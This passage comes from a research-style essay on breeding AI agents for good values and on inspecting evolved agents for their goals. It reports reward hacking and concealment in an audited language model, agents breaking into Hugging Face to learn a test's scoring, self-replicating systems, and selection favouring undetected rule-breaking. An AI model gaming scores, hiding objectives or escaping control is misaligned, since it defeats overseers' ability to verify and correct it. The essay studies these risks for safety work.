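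Biologists have a fair idea of how this happened. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) describes the main mechanisms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. An animal may help a companion that is likely to return the favour, or help others and so earn a reputation that brings it help later. It may help relatives, which tend to carry the same genes. A group of cooperators may do better than a group of loners. Vampire bats bring up blood for groupmates that have failed to feed that night, and people around the world often make some sacrifice to help strangers.

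These mechanisms also limit who receives kindness. Chimpanzees are generous within their own troop and vicious towards other troops, and Hendrycks traces human racism and xenophobia to the same habit of favouring kin. This is a problem for a breeding programme because the agents should care about people, who are not part of the population being bred. Waibel and colleagues' cloned robots evolved to share with one another. Hendrycks expects evolved AIs to favour each other in the same way and leave people out, since people are not their relatives and would have little to offer a much more capable agent in return.

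A breeder of artificial agents could reward kindness to people directly. That may well be a better plan, but human evolution is a weak precedent for it, because nobody selected early humans for how they treated another species.

### Judging people by human standards

A more basic difficulty with the precedent is that people judge human values good by standards that came from human evolution. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Hendrycks cites an estimate that infanticide causes a quarter of cub deaths. If lions could reason about morality, they might see nothing wrong with this and conclude that selection had given them good values.

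Humans' approval of their own values is little evidence of how often selection produces good ones, because an intelligent species would probably approve of its own values whether selection produced humane values half the time or once in a million tries. Suppose 100 species with different values became intelligent enough to ask whether selection produces good values, and each approved of its own. All 100 would conclude that it does, but a designer who wanted agents with human values might accept only one of them.

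(The approval is not automatic. People dislike a good deal of what selection gave them, including xenophobia and an appetite for sugar that does harm where food is plentiful. So human standards do more than endorse whatever evolved, but by those standards the result is mixed.)

It is reasonable to use human values as the standard, since they are what the designers want, but it is a mistake to then count human evolution as a test of whether selection meets that standard. The remaining sample consists of other animals, including bats, lions, cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young, and the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it. Few of these would be a good model for a powerful machine. But none of them has anything like human intelligence, so they are a poor guide to what selection would do with more capable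 agents. The sample also underrepresents failures, because animals whose drives led them towards predators tended to leave no descendants to study.

### Did people keep the goal that selection gave them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, takes human evolution as a warning. He argues that selection pushed humans for a very long time towards one simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that reach the next generation, through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. Yet hardly anyone tries to maximise it. People want things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex, food and company, and they invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI very hard on an exact criterion need not produce an AI that pursues that criterion,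 especially once it has options that did not exist in training.

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, objects that fitness was never the target. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 16 have two copies of the dark variant, and 48 have one of each. The breeder lets all of the light moths, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of the dark ones reproduce. The light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. If every breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each copy of the light variant leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5.

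Those two numbers are the variants' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths. It would be odd to say the breeder was aiming for fitness, because whichever colour the breeder chose would have been fitter. Sotala thinks the same is true in the wild. Dark moths spread when soot blackened English towns, because birds found the light ones more easily, and light moths spread again when the air cleared. Selection favoured opposite traits in the two periods, although fitness rose in both.

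On this view, human evolution should be judged by whether people still want the particular things that selection favoured, and Sotala thinks they mostly do. Those things include sex, having children and looking after them, as well as things that have little to do with children. How much weight people give each one depends on their circumstances. His evidence is that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, so they prefer to have few. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers and herders can put children to work early, and they have larger families. Small families in rich countries may therefore result from the same old desires under new conditions. In a 2022 poll that Sotala cites, only 22% of people neither had children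 nor wanted any.

This is good evidence against the simplest account of contraception, in which people had children only because they desired sex, until the pill separated sex from reproduction. But infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. Sperm banks also make it possible for a man who cares mainly about his genetic fitness to father hundreds of children with almost no effort or expense, yet very few men try. Sotala answers that sperm banks did not exist when these desires evolved, so selection never favoured a desire to use them. That explains the behaviour, but it is close to Yudkowsky's argument.

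The two disagree less than they seem to. Sotala accepts that a drive can persist after its consequences have changed, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history gives reason to expect an AI to become unrecognizably different from what its trainers selected.

Colour spreads among wild moths because it affects survival, whereas the breeder selects moths directly for their colour. Reproduction is therefore a more natural description of the target in the wild than in the breeder's shed. A team that breeds agents is like the moth breeder, since it chooses the criterion and can hold it fixed. Sotala thinks this is a reason to expect AIs to keep the trait they were bred for more firmly than people have kept theirs.

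For predicting an agent's values, Yudkowsky's argument implies that the fitness function is a poor guide even when the team has written it perfectly. The agent may have a collection of drives that merely went together with high scores. Sotala's implies that the team can predict a good deal, but only from the history of which behaviour earned copies in which situations. Either way, the scoring rule alone is not enough. (The thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiment fits both accounts, since selection would favour it and it would remain after drinking had become pointless.)

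Sotala's optimism depends on the breeder being able to see the trait. A moth's lightness is visible, but the team in the white-wall example can see only where the food goes. In practice, selecting "for human values" would mean selecting for conduct that an evaluator approves of. If the agents keep what selection favoured, they will keep whatever produced that conduct, whether or not that was human values.

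### Values as stand-ins for natural selection

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) draws on the work of the psychologist Donald Campbell to explain why selection left people with so many separate desires. Natural selection removes animals that eat poisonous berries. But if an animal spits out anything bitter, its sense of taste makes it reject a bad action before the action can kill it. Campbell called such a mechanism a vicarious selector, meaning a stand-in for natural selection.

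Stand-ins can be wrong, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Heylighen argues that evolution kept adding more of them to correct the mistakes, with later ones generally anticipating events further ahead. For example, pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, but an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush altogether. In people, the additions include beliefs, reasoning and social norms. Heylighen stresses that these mechanisms never combine into a single score. Each responds to its own part of the situation, and a person deciding what to do has to settle the conflicts between them.

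If that is right, even a criterion as simple as reproductive success can produce complicated values, provided that the animals face enough different dangers. A team that wants to breed agents with complicated values would then need to vary the selection environments at least as much as it refines the scoring rule, though variety alone would not make those values good.

Heylighen does not think present language models have values of this kind. A living thing has to keep finding food and repairing itself or it dies, and its stand-ins evolved to serve that need. A language model produces answers for people, and if its electricity failed, it would stop without trying to restore the supply. Its preferences come from human writing and from training on people's feedback. Heylighen calls these "acquired preferences", in contrast to an organism's "inherent values". He concludes that such models have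 no drive to survive or dominate. Because they are under pressure to please users, he worries that they will agree with people whose beliefs are false or unhealthy.

This may be right about where the preferences come from, but it is less reassuring about how agents will behave. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. An agent can do that without an urge to survive. These agents came from other kinds of training, so the incident isn't evidence about breeding in particular.

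The reassurance is even weaker for agents produced by evolutionary selection. By Heylighen's own account, individuals evolve drives that stand in for whatever determines which of them leave copies. The score determines this in a breeding programme, so agents that evolve over many generations could acquire lasting drives that stand in for the score. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated agents evolved an inherited reward for food within a few hundred generations.

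Starting the search from a language model instead of random weights might help. Heylighen thinks that these models pick up human values along with human knowledge, because the text they learn from contains both. The first designs would then already lean towards the intended goal, but any of those preferences that did not affect the score could still drift away.

### Wild selection or domestication?

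Hendrycks worries more about competition between companies and between armies than about what a careful team would breed. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three. Hendrycks argues that the kinds that spread fastest will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. His example is a company that tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law" while a rival tells its agent not to break the law. The first agent can do everything the second can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. Similarly, a system that has become part of everything a company does is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch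 off.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions leave out who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people often killed dogs that attacked them or kept them from breeding. The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction, and AI developers still do, since they decide which systems to copy, change or drop. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which escaped this control and competed to copy themselves would be very dangerous.

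Breeding agents for good values is domestication by this definition, but the pressure Hendrycks describes can still arise within it. Suppose a willingness to break rules when nobody is looking raises an agent's score by 5%, and the number of copies is proportional to the score. If one agent in 1,000 has this willingness at the start, such agents will be the majority after 142 generations. Waibel and colleagues ran their search for 500 generations. Now suppose inspectors catch and remove 5% of the rule-breakers in every generation before copying. The rule-breakers then slowly decline, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1.

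Much of the disagreement is about how large the rewards for rule-breaking will be and how well inspection will work. Hendrycks expects competition to raise the rewards and weaken inspection. Boudry and Friederich expect pressure from customers and regulators to have the opposite effect, as it did in aviation, where airlines competed for passengers and flying became much safer. But plane crashes are hard to hide, whereas an agent's maker loses no customers when the agent breaks a rule without anyone noticing. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for visible failures than for concealed ones.

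Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise a different objection in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They don't find the comparison with farm animals and crops reassuring, because people bred those for traits such as milk yield or large ears of corn, which have little to do with whether anyone can control them. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may make them harder to control.

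Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that developers have improved chess programs for decades without making them any harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is not very strong, because the dispute is about agents that understand their situation. Boudry and Friederich's own paper describes a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and notes that the program has no idea what it is or how people trained it.

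Boudry's argument is stronger for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem. People chose the coding benchmarks that largely decide which agents become parents, and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to do it. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but a system that has them could later escape the breeder's control.

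### What did breeders select in dogs?

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge, because people will have to judge complex AIs by outward behaviour and will miss rare disasters. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people will probably have to judge AIs this way and that doing so carries some risk. But he points out that the same was true of all breeding until recently, since people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics.

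Breeders did not always get the results they wanted. *The Selfish Machine* mentions that breeding potatoes sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and made the plants poisonous. A breeder who looked only at size and yield would have had no warning. With plants and dogs, such failures were usually small enough that breeders could survive them and learn from them.

We also don't know what breeders selected when they selected friendly dogs. They could see how a dog behaved around people, but it might have behaved well because it was fond of people in general, because it was attached to its owner, or because it was timid and slow to react to everything. Breeders might have kept all three kinds of dog. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs that people bred to be vicious towards other animals or strangers but not towards their guardians. Breeding can evidently produce good conduct towards the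 breeder without any general goodwill.

Better evidence would come from dogs in situations that played no part in their breeding, such as meeting strangers when hungry, with no owner nearby. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay on the brooms claims, without giving data, that feral dogs are still friendlier to people than wolves are, even though nobody now controls their breeding. If this is right, breeding produced a value in the thin sense of a stable disposition, one that lasts without supervision. It would still be unclear whether the dogs care about people's welfare, because a friendly dog might just enjoy company.

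Dogs presumably do not know what breeders are looking for. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI that understood the selection criteria would probably hide its motives. But they reply that this argument is nearly circular, because it assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They say that selection could produce such deception only if the deception built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

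Something very similar happened with Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to pass his replication test without any selfish motive to hide. But the organisms copied themselves and Ofria only removed some of them, so they were at best half domesticated and are not a clean counterexample.

### What the precedent supports

Human evolution shows that selection can produce beings who care about others, but selection was not the only cause. People whose values others admire also grew up among other people and learned norms from them. Hendrycks thinks strong norms are necessary to restrain some evolved tendencies, including xenophobia. A search that copied natural selection but left out this upbringing would omit part of the process that produced these values.

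We can't estimate how often selection produces good values from human evolution, because humans are a single case that the people asking the question did not pick at random. The rate might be high or tiny, and it might be different for a search that scores software on office tasks. Selection also did not produce good values in every human. Heylighen points to the wars, coups and poisonings by which people have fought for power, and a team breeding agents would want to know how they behave with power before giving them any.

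Human evolution also offers no way to check a particular agent's values. Natural selection worked through survival and reproduction, and no one had to find out what an ancestor wanted. People judge each other's motives using shared assumptions that may not hold for an agent that a team has bred, so the team would need another way to tell a kind agent from one that only behaved kindly during selection.

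## Can an evolved agent's values be found by looking inside it?

A team that evolves an agent can read every number in its genotype, and any values it has must depend on those numbers. But selection acts only on behaviour, so storing its values in one place or in a form that people can understand doesn't help an agent reproduce.

Suppose two food-sharing robots act identically in every test. One has a part that rates situations and another that steers towards the highly rated ones. The other robot makes the same movements using many small reflexes. Both get the same score, but the first design may evolve more slowly because more has to be right for it to work. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, compared several designs of simulated agent. Among agents that could not learn, those with one network to predict the results of actions and another to rate the results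 did worse than the best single-network design. Batali and Grundy think the extra network was probably the cause, since it added about 35% more connection weights to the search.

Selection also doesn't determine which neuron takes on which role. In Waibel and colleagues' 33-weight controller, swapping two of the three intermediate neurons along with all their connections changes the genotype but leaves the robot's behavior exactly the same. Three neurons can be arranged in six equivalent ways, and a layer of 100 can be arranged in more than 10<sup>157</sup>. Learning what a neuron does in one evolutionary run is therefore little help in working out what the neuron in the same position does in another.

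Agents that learn during their lives are a partial exception. Learning needs a standard of better and worse, and if the agent learned that standard too, it must have used another standard to learn it. Batali and Grundy conclude that at least one standard has to be inborn. That standard need not be a separate part of the agent. *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, by Rohde and Di Paolo, points to earlier experiments, the first by Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer, in which one network with fixed connections both produced an agent's behaviour and adjusted it over time.

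### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

Designers can make an agent's values easier to find by building in an evaluation network, which scores situations as good or bad and guides the agent's learning. David Ackley and Michael Littman did this in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the experiment. Agents wandered over a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. They gained energy by eating, reproduced when they had enough, and died if they ran out or a predator caught them. There was no separate fitness function, so the genotypes that spread were those of agents that survived and reproduced.

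Each agent inherited two small networks. The evaluation network turned the agent's current situation into a single number, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The action network chose one of four moves. It started with inherited weights, which then changed through learning. At every step the agent compared its latest rating with the one before:

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here *E* is the evaluation network and *x* is what the agent senses. A positive *r* made the agent more likely to repeat its last move in similar circumstances, and a negative *r* made it less likely. So an inspector who wants to know what these agents will learn to pursue knows to read the weights of *E*.

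Populations with both learning and evolution survived longest. Those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman then looked at how much particular genes varied across a population over time. Early in the run, the genes that gave a high rating to being near food were nearly the same in every agent, while the genes for the first moves towards food varied. Later this reversed. Agents were now born approaching food, so they no longer needed the rating to learn to do it, and the rating was free to drift.

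The same thing happened with predators, which Ackley and Littman called carnivores. *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, quotes their explanation that a good action network had "apparently shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function". An agent born able to evade carnivores doesn't need to learn how. Its evaluation network can then come to evaluate carnivores wrongly without the agent having fewer offspring.

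The evaluation network was most informative to an inspector while the agents were still learning. After enough successful evolution, it could contain goals that the agents no longer acted on. Those goals might matter again if conditions changed and the agents had to relearn something.

The evidence for shielding is fairly limited. Mitchell and Forrest noted that nobody had fully analysed the related change in the food genes or measured how strong it was. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) wrote in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original report also gave few settings and no statistical tests. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population. Populations with both learning and evolution survived 1,075 steps on average, those with only learning 1,015, those with only evolution 837, and agents that moved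 at random 864. These trials can't confirm or refute shielding, because each stopped after 2,000 steps, while Ackley and Littman's observations came from runs of more than three million.

### Batali and Grundy's small worlds

Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks received the agent's own health and energy as inputs, which made their task easy. Batali and Grundy wanted to know what would evolve without such obvious clues. Their worlds had only 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and four actions. An agent saw its current state's number as four binary digits and chose an action, which took it to another state. That state was worth −1, 0 or +1 in fitness, but the agent never learned its value.

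There were three worlds. In count-flip, each action flipped one of the four digits, and the best states had exactly two ones. In mod-inc, each action moved the agent forward by that action's number, and a state's value depended on its remainder when divided by 3. In small-world, actions moved the agent forward one, two or three places. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 were worth +1, the state after each was worth −1, and the rest were worth 0.

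Each population had 60 agents, and Batali and Grundy ran every combination of world and design ten times. One design closely followed Ackley and Littman's, with an action network that learned and a fixed evaluation network (they call it a reinforcement network). After 200 generations, with 100 passes through the 16 states in each life, the averages were roughly these:

| World | Mean fitness | Correlation between ratings and true worth |
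| --- | --- | --- |
| Count-flip | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.58 | 0.7 |

The agents did about as well in count-flip as in small-world, although their ratings were much less accurate in count-flip. Learning reliably helped only in small-world, where it is fairly easy to discover what actions do and which states are good, but harder to work out directly which action to take. In the other worlds the agents mostly inherited their behaviour. A high score is therefore not evidence that an evaluation network contains an accurate version of the goal.

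Even in small-world the ratings were distorted, and Batali and Grundy print the complete evaluation network outputs of one agent from generation 200:

| True worth | Ratings by state |
| --- | --- |
| +1 | 0: 1.000; 4: 1.000; 8: 1.000; 12: 0.984 |
| −1 | 1: 0.004; 5: 0.000; 9: 0.261; 13: 0.005 |
| 0 | 2: 0.992; 6: 0.145; 10: 1.000; 14: 0.745 |
| 0 | 3: 0.001; 7: 0.000; 11: 0.001; 15: 0.000 |

The network gives all the good states high ratings and the bad ones low ratings. But it rates states 2, 10 and 14 almost as highly as the good ones, though they are worth nothing.

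State 12 shows why this helps. From there, actions 0 and 3 lead to state 13 (worth −1), action 1 leads to state 14, and action 2 leads to state 15. The agent is born choosing action 0, which is harmful. Its learning rule treats any rating above 0.5 as a success and any other as a failure. The network rates state 13 at 0.005, so the agent learns to avoid actions 0 and 3. It rates state 14 at 0.745, so the agent learns to choose action 1. If the network had rated only the +1 states highly, all four actions would have counted as failures, and learning would not have favored state 14 over state 13.

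No action leads from one +1 state to another, so an agent in state 0, 4, 8 or 12 can earn at most zero on its next move. The overrated states 2, 10 and 14 are each two places beyond one of these and give the agent somewhere safe to go. But overrating them also causes the agent's only two mistakes. From state 7 it usually goes to 10 when it could reach 8, which is worth +1, and from 11 it usually goes to 14 when it could reach 12, also worth +1. If the agent always took its most likely action, it would earn +1 per pass through the states before learning and +10 afterwards, out of a possible 12.

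Reading this evaluation network would be useful. An inspector might describe the agent's taste as "even-numbered states, except 6". That description would be wrong about what the agent was selected for, but it would be roughly right about what the agent learns to seek and would suggest where to look for the two mistakes. An agent of a different design, which learned to predict its own ratings, evolved high ratings for the same seven states, so the pattern was probably not a fluke.

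### Two distortions that work together

Another of Batali and Grundy's designs is much harder to interpret. These agents had a model network that predicted the next state and an evaluation network that rated that predicted state. The agent usually took the action whose predicted state was rated highest, and it trained its model network on what actually happened.

One evolved agent had inherited a strong bias to predict a 1 as the first binary digit, so it predicted states 8 to 15 whichever action it took. This did less harm than it might have, because in small-world state 0 is worth the same as state 8, state 1 the same as state 9, and so on. The agent's evaluation network gave 0.215 to state 8 and 0.224 to state 12, but less than 0.01 to every other state, including states 0 (0.004) and 4 (0.002), which were worth just as much.

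From state 1, the agent reliably went to state 4. Its model wrongly predicted that this action led to state 8, and its evaluation network wrongly rated state 8 highly, so the two errors combined to produce the right action. Someone who read only the evaluation network would think the agent wanted to reach states 8 and 12 and hardly cared about 0 and 4. If they read only the model, they would find most of its predictions wrong and might expect the agent to perform poorly.

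If we replaced the model with a perfect one and left the ratings alone, the agent would do worse in some states. From state 3 it would start going to 6, which is worth nothing, because it rates 6 slightly above 4. From state 13 it would go to 14 instead of 0. It would do better in several other states, including 2, 6 and 9, where the old model did not distinguish good actions from bad ones. So the agent's good behaviour depends on both errors only in some states, and in those states correcting one network alone causes a new mistake.

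Batali and Grundy trace the distortions to the order in which the two networks evolved. In the first generations the ratings were close to random, so an accurate model was no advantage. The agents that did best had models whose errors happened to cancel the errors in their ratings. Later evaluation networks received only distorted predictions, and selection favoured ratings that worked with them. Selection never favoured accuracy in either network. The average model error rose slightly over the generations, even though each agent trained its model directly on the world.

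The worst case for an inspector was a version of this design that could not learn. In count-flip, its evaluation network's ratings of states had a slightly negative average correlation with their true worth throughout, so the network tended to favour the wrong states. Mean fitness still rose from 0.23 at generation 50 to 0.53 at generation 200.

With an agent this small, an inspector can easily run all 64 combinations of state and action through both networks together and see which action the agent would choose in each state. But this produces a list of the agent's behaviour, which the inspector could have made without looking inside the agent. Examining the agent's parts would be worthwhile only if it predicted behaviour in states outside the list.

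An agent's rating of its own performance can also depend on how it moves. Rohde and Di Paolo evolved a simulated two-wheeled robot to drive towards lights and to output a signal showing how well it was doing. The neuron that produced the signal had an output near 0 when the left sensor detected no light, about 0.5 when both sensors detected it, and about 0.8 when only the left one did. This made sense as a rating only because of how the robot moved. It turned right until its left sensor detected the light, approached in a slightly crooked line, and then circled the light anticlockwise, which kept the light on its left.

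Rohde and Di Paolo then fixed the signal and used it as the fitness function while three connections from sensors to wheels evolved. Light-seeking deteriorated quickly, and after 50 generations the robot avoided the light. Light-seeking should have survived if the signal by itself had meant "near the light", but the signal rewarded having light on the left, which the robot could achieve without approaching it. The same could happen to a team that found a reliable value signal inside an evolved agent and trained the agent further on it.

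### Evolved networks without an evaluation part

Most evolved networks have no part that designers set aside for values, and researchers who wanted to understand them have had to work out everything from the connections and the behaviour. Randall Beer has probably taken this furthest. Beer's agents use networks in which each neuron's activity *y* changes continuously:

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i$$

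The activity decays at a speed set by τ, and the other neurons raise or lower it through the weights *w*. *I* is input from the sensors. The function σ keeps each neuron's output between 0 and 1, and θ shifts the point at which the neuron responds.

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer analysed a 14-neuron agent that moved from side to side under falling objects and had evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The agent first centred itself under the object, then scanned back and forth across it before staying or moving away. By swapping a circle for a diamond in mid-fall, Beer showed that the agent committed gradually to catching or avoiding the object. Beer could trace how the neural connections produced this behaviour, but only by treating the network, the body and the falling object as a single system.

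Beer needed a long paper to explain in depth how a very small agent catches circles. The paper does not identify a component that represents catching circles as worth doing, and Beer already knew from the fitness function what the agent had been selected to do. An inspector without that knowledge could still have described the states the whole system tends to settle into. This tendency would be a value in the thin sense of a stable disposition, and the description would hold for the objects and conditions the inspector had analysed.

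Eytan Ruppin's group used a method from neuroscience, damaging parts of an evolved network to see what the agent could no longer do. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, from 2001, Ranit Aharonov-Barki, Tuvik Beker and Ruppin studied foraging agents with at most a few dozen neurons. They repeatedly found a "command neuron" that switched the agent between exploring and grazing. In agents that could not sense their position, the neuron relied on an evolved short-term memory, which the researchers had not specified.

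Damaging one neuron at a time can be misleading. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to make an agent eat. Removing one changes nothing, so each appears useless, but removing both stops the agent eating. Ruppin's group dealt with this by damaging many combinations and, in later work, by dividing the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

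Here *N* is the set of all *n* neurons, and *v*(*S*) is the agent's performance when only the neurons in *S* work. The formula averages how much neuron *i* adds to performance over every possible order of switching the neurons on. In the example, each neuron gets half the credit. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible combinations and 100 have about 10<sup>30</sup>, so larger networks require sampling.

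The command neuron is the closest thing in this work to a motive, because it changes what the agent is currently trying to do. But lesions only measure how much each neuron contributes to a score the researcher has already chosen. In the white-wall robot, they could show which neurons are necessary for delivering food, but the inspector would have to think of checking separately whether those neurons respond to hunger or to white paint.

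### Audits of language models

Researchers have recently made more progress with language models, which are far larger but contain many internal patterns that correspond to human concepts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity using a small number of active "features" out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea. The evidence on language models discussed here comes from models trained by gradient methods.

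*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, reports the closest experiment to a search for values. They taught a model, through invented documents, about supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited some that this training had not covered, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim as well as a set of habits. It would not admit to this when asked.

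Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, clever questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. So inspection can find a planted objective that conversation has missed, at least when the inspectors can also read the training data.

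Anthropic later built AI agents to do the auditing. Its report *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) found that an agent working alone identified the same model's planted objective 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench*, by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (early 2026), tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour between them. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and examined the answers. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

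Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, from October 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues compared models before and after training on a single topic. They could identify the topic from the difference in internal activity on the first few words of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training largely removed the trace.

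Inspectors can also look for signs that an agent recognises a test, which is a more limited aim than finding its goals. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found internal patterns connected with recognising that a scenario was artificial. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave somewhat more often. This is direct evidence that good behaviour in a test can depend partly on recognising the test. Inspectors could try the same intervention on the agents that survive a breeding programme.

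How much of this applies to evolved agents depends on what the search changes. If it evolves only the code around a frozen language model, the model's internal patterns don't change, and inspectors can keep using the tools they built for it. If evolution strategies tune the weights, the model's concepts probably survive in part. The drift that Hoy and colleagues measured hardly affected the task, but it might make a tool fitted to the original weights less reliable, so a team would need to check. If the search starts from random weights, nothing encourages human concepts to appear.

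An evolved agent also lacks one of the auditors' best sources of evidence, the training data. Marks and colleagues' model had read documents about the flaws it came to exploit, and the auditors could find those documents. A white-seeking robot got its goal from a long series of scores, and the nearest thing to its training data is a record of the selection environments, in which every success by the white wall is also a success with a hungry neighbour. Marks and colleagues could also tell the teams whether their answers were right, but nobody can do that for an agent whose values emerged during the search. Bailey argues that when something acts in a complex, open-ended real environment, the rewards behind its behaviour are hard to identify, partly because its goals develop from within and keep changing as the environment does.

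### Readable genotypes

One response is to evolve agents with rules that people can read. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced Ackley and Littman's networks with short lists of rules. Each rule has a condition and a set of preferred actions, and a later rule applies only to the extent that the earlier ones do not. Populations with rule lists survived 1,277 steps on average, about 202 more than those with neural networks, so the more structured design did not reduce performance.

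It is less certain that anyone can read the lists. Each agent's action list had just two rules, but each rule's condition compared a weighted sum of 28 inputs with a threshold. The list therefore contained 58 numbers, not counting the preferred actions, while the network it replaced had 56 weights. A condition can also be partly met, so both rules usually contribute to a decision. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo call the lists more interpretable "in principle" and leave interpreting them to future work.

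Program code and prompts are easier to read, but reading them does not always reveal what they will do. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the AFlow program produced a workflow that wrote several answers and kept the best. An inspector would have found nothing sinister in it, yet it made the agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The change came from how the language model chose among its answers, which the genotype does not record.

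A team can instead make simplicity part of the fitness score. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson selected networks for performance and for having fewer or shorter connections. The networks divided into fairly separate parts, which they rarely did when selected for performance alone. Separate parts are easier to study, but this procedure does not ensure that any of them records the agent's values.

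### Keeping the built-in goals in use

Shielding and distortion both arise because inherited behaviour can substitute for an inherited goal. One remedy is to stop agents from inheriting behaviour. Batali and Grundy tried this by giving each newborn a random action network, so that it depended on its inherited ratings. The ratings became more accurate in one of the two designs they tested and stayed about as accurate in the other. Fitness fell in both because every agent had to start from scratch.

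Damoulas and colleagues found a setting where such a restriction helps. Their simulated agents had internal needs to satisfy, and in one experiment the effect of every action reversed each generation, so an action that had satisfied a need for the parents made it worse for the children. Agents that inherited a reward function and learned their behaviour coped well and could achieve perfect scores. Agents that inherited their preferences among actions did badly after each reversal, even when reversals came only every 600 generations.

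A breeding programme could copy this by changing which actions work while keeping the intended goal the same. Inherited habits would then be unreliable, and selection would keep acting on the inherited goal. Selection might still favour a proxy for the intended goal, but the inspector would at least be reading a part of the agent that mattered in recent generations.

A reading of an agent's values can also go out of date. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that agents evolving together are part of one another's environment. As they change, the reward function that would serve each of them best changes too, so there may be no final set of values for the population to reach.

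### Records of ancestry

With a record of every ancestor, a team can see which genes selection was keeping unchanged, as Ackley and Littman did. Suppose each weight has a 5% chance of changing in each generation. A weight that doesn't affect fitness has about a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 generations unchanged in a given lineage (0.95<sup>100</sup>). If a weight in the evaluation network lasted that long, selection was probably removing the agents in which it changed.

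A network with thousands of weights would contain a few conserved ones by luck. Similarity across a population can also come from a recent shared ancestor, so it is better to compare lineages that separated long ago. A conserved weight has mattered for fitness in the selection environments, but so has the weight that makes a robot seek white walls. The team can use the record to decide which parts of an agent to examine first and to find roughly when an unwelcome change appeared, but not to determine which goal a part serves.

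Such records take few resources to keep and are hard to reconstruct afterwards. They are less useful for evolution strategies, where no individual has descendants of its own.

### Selecting on internal signs

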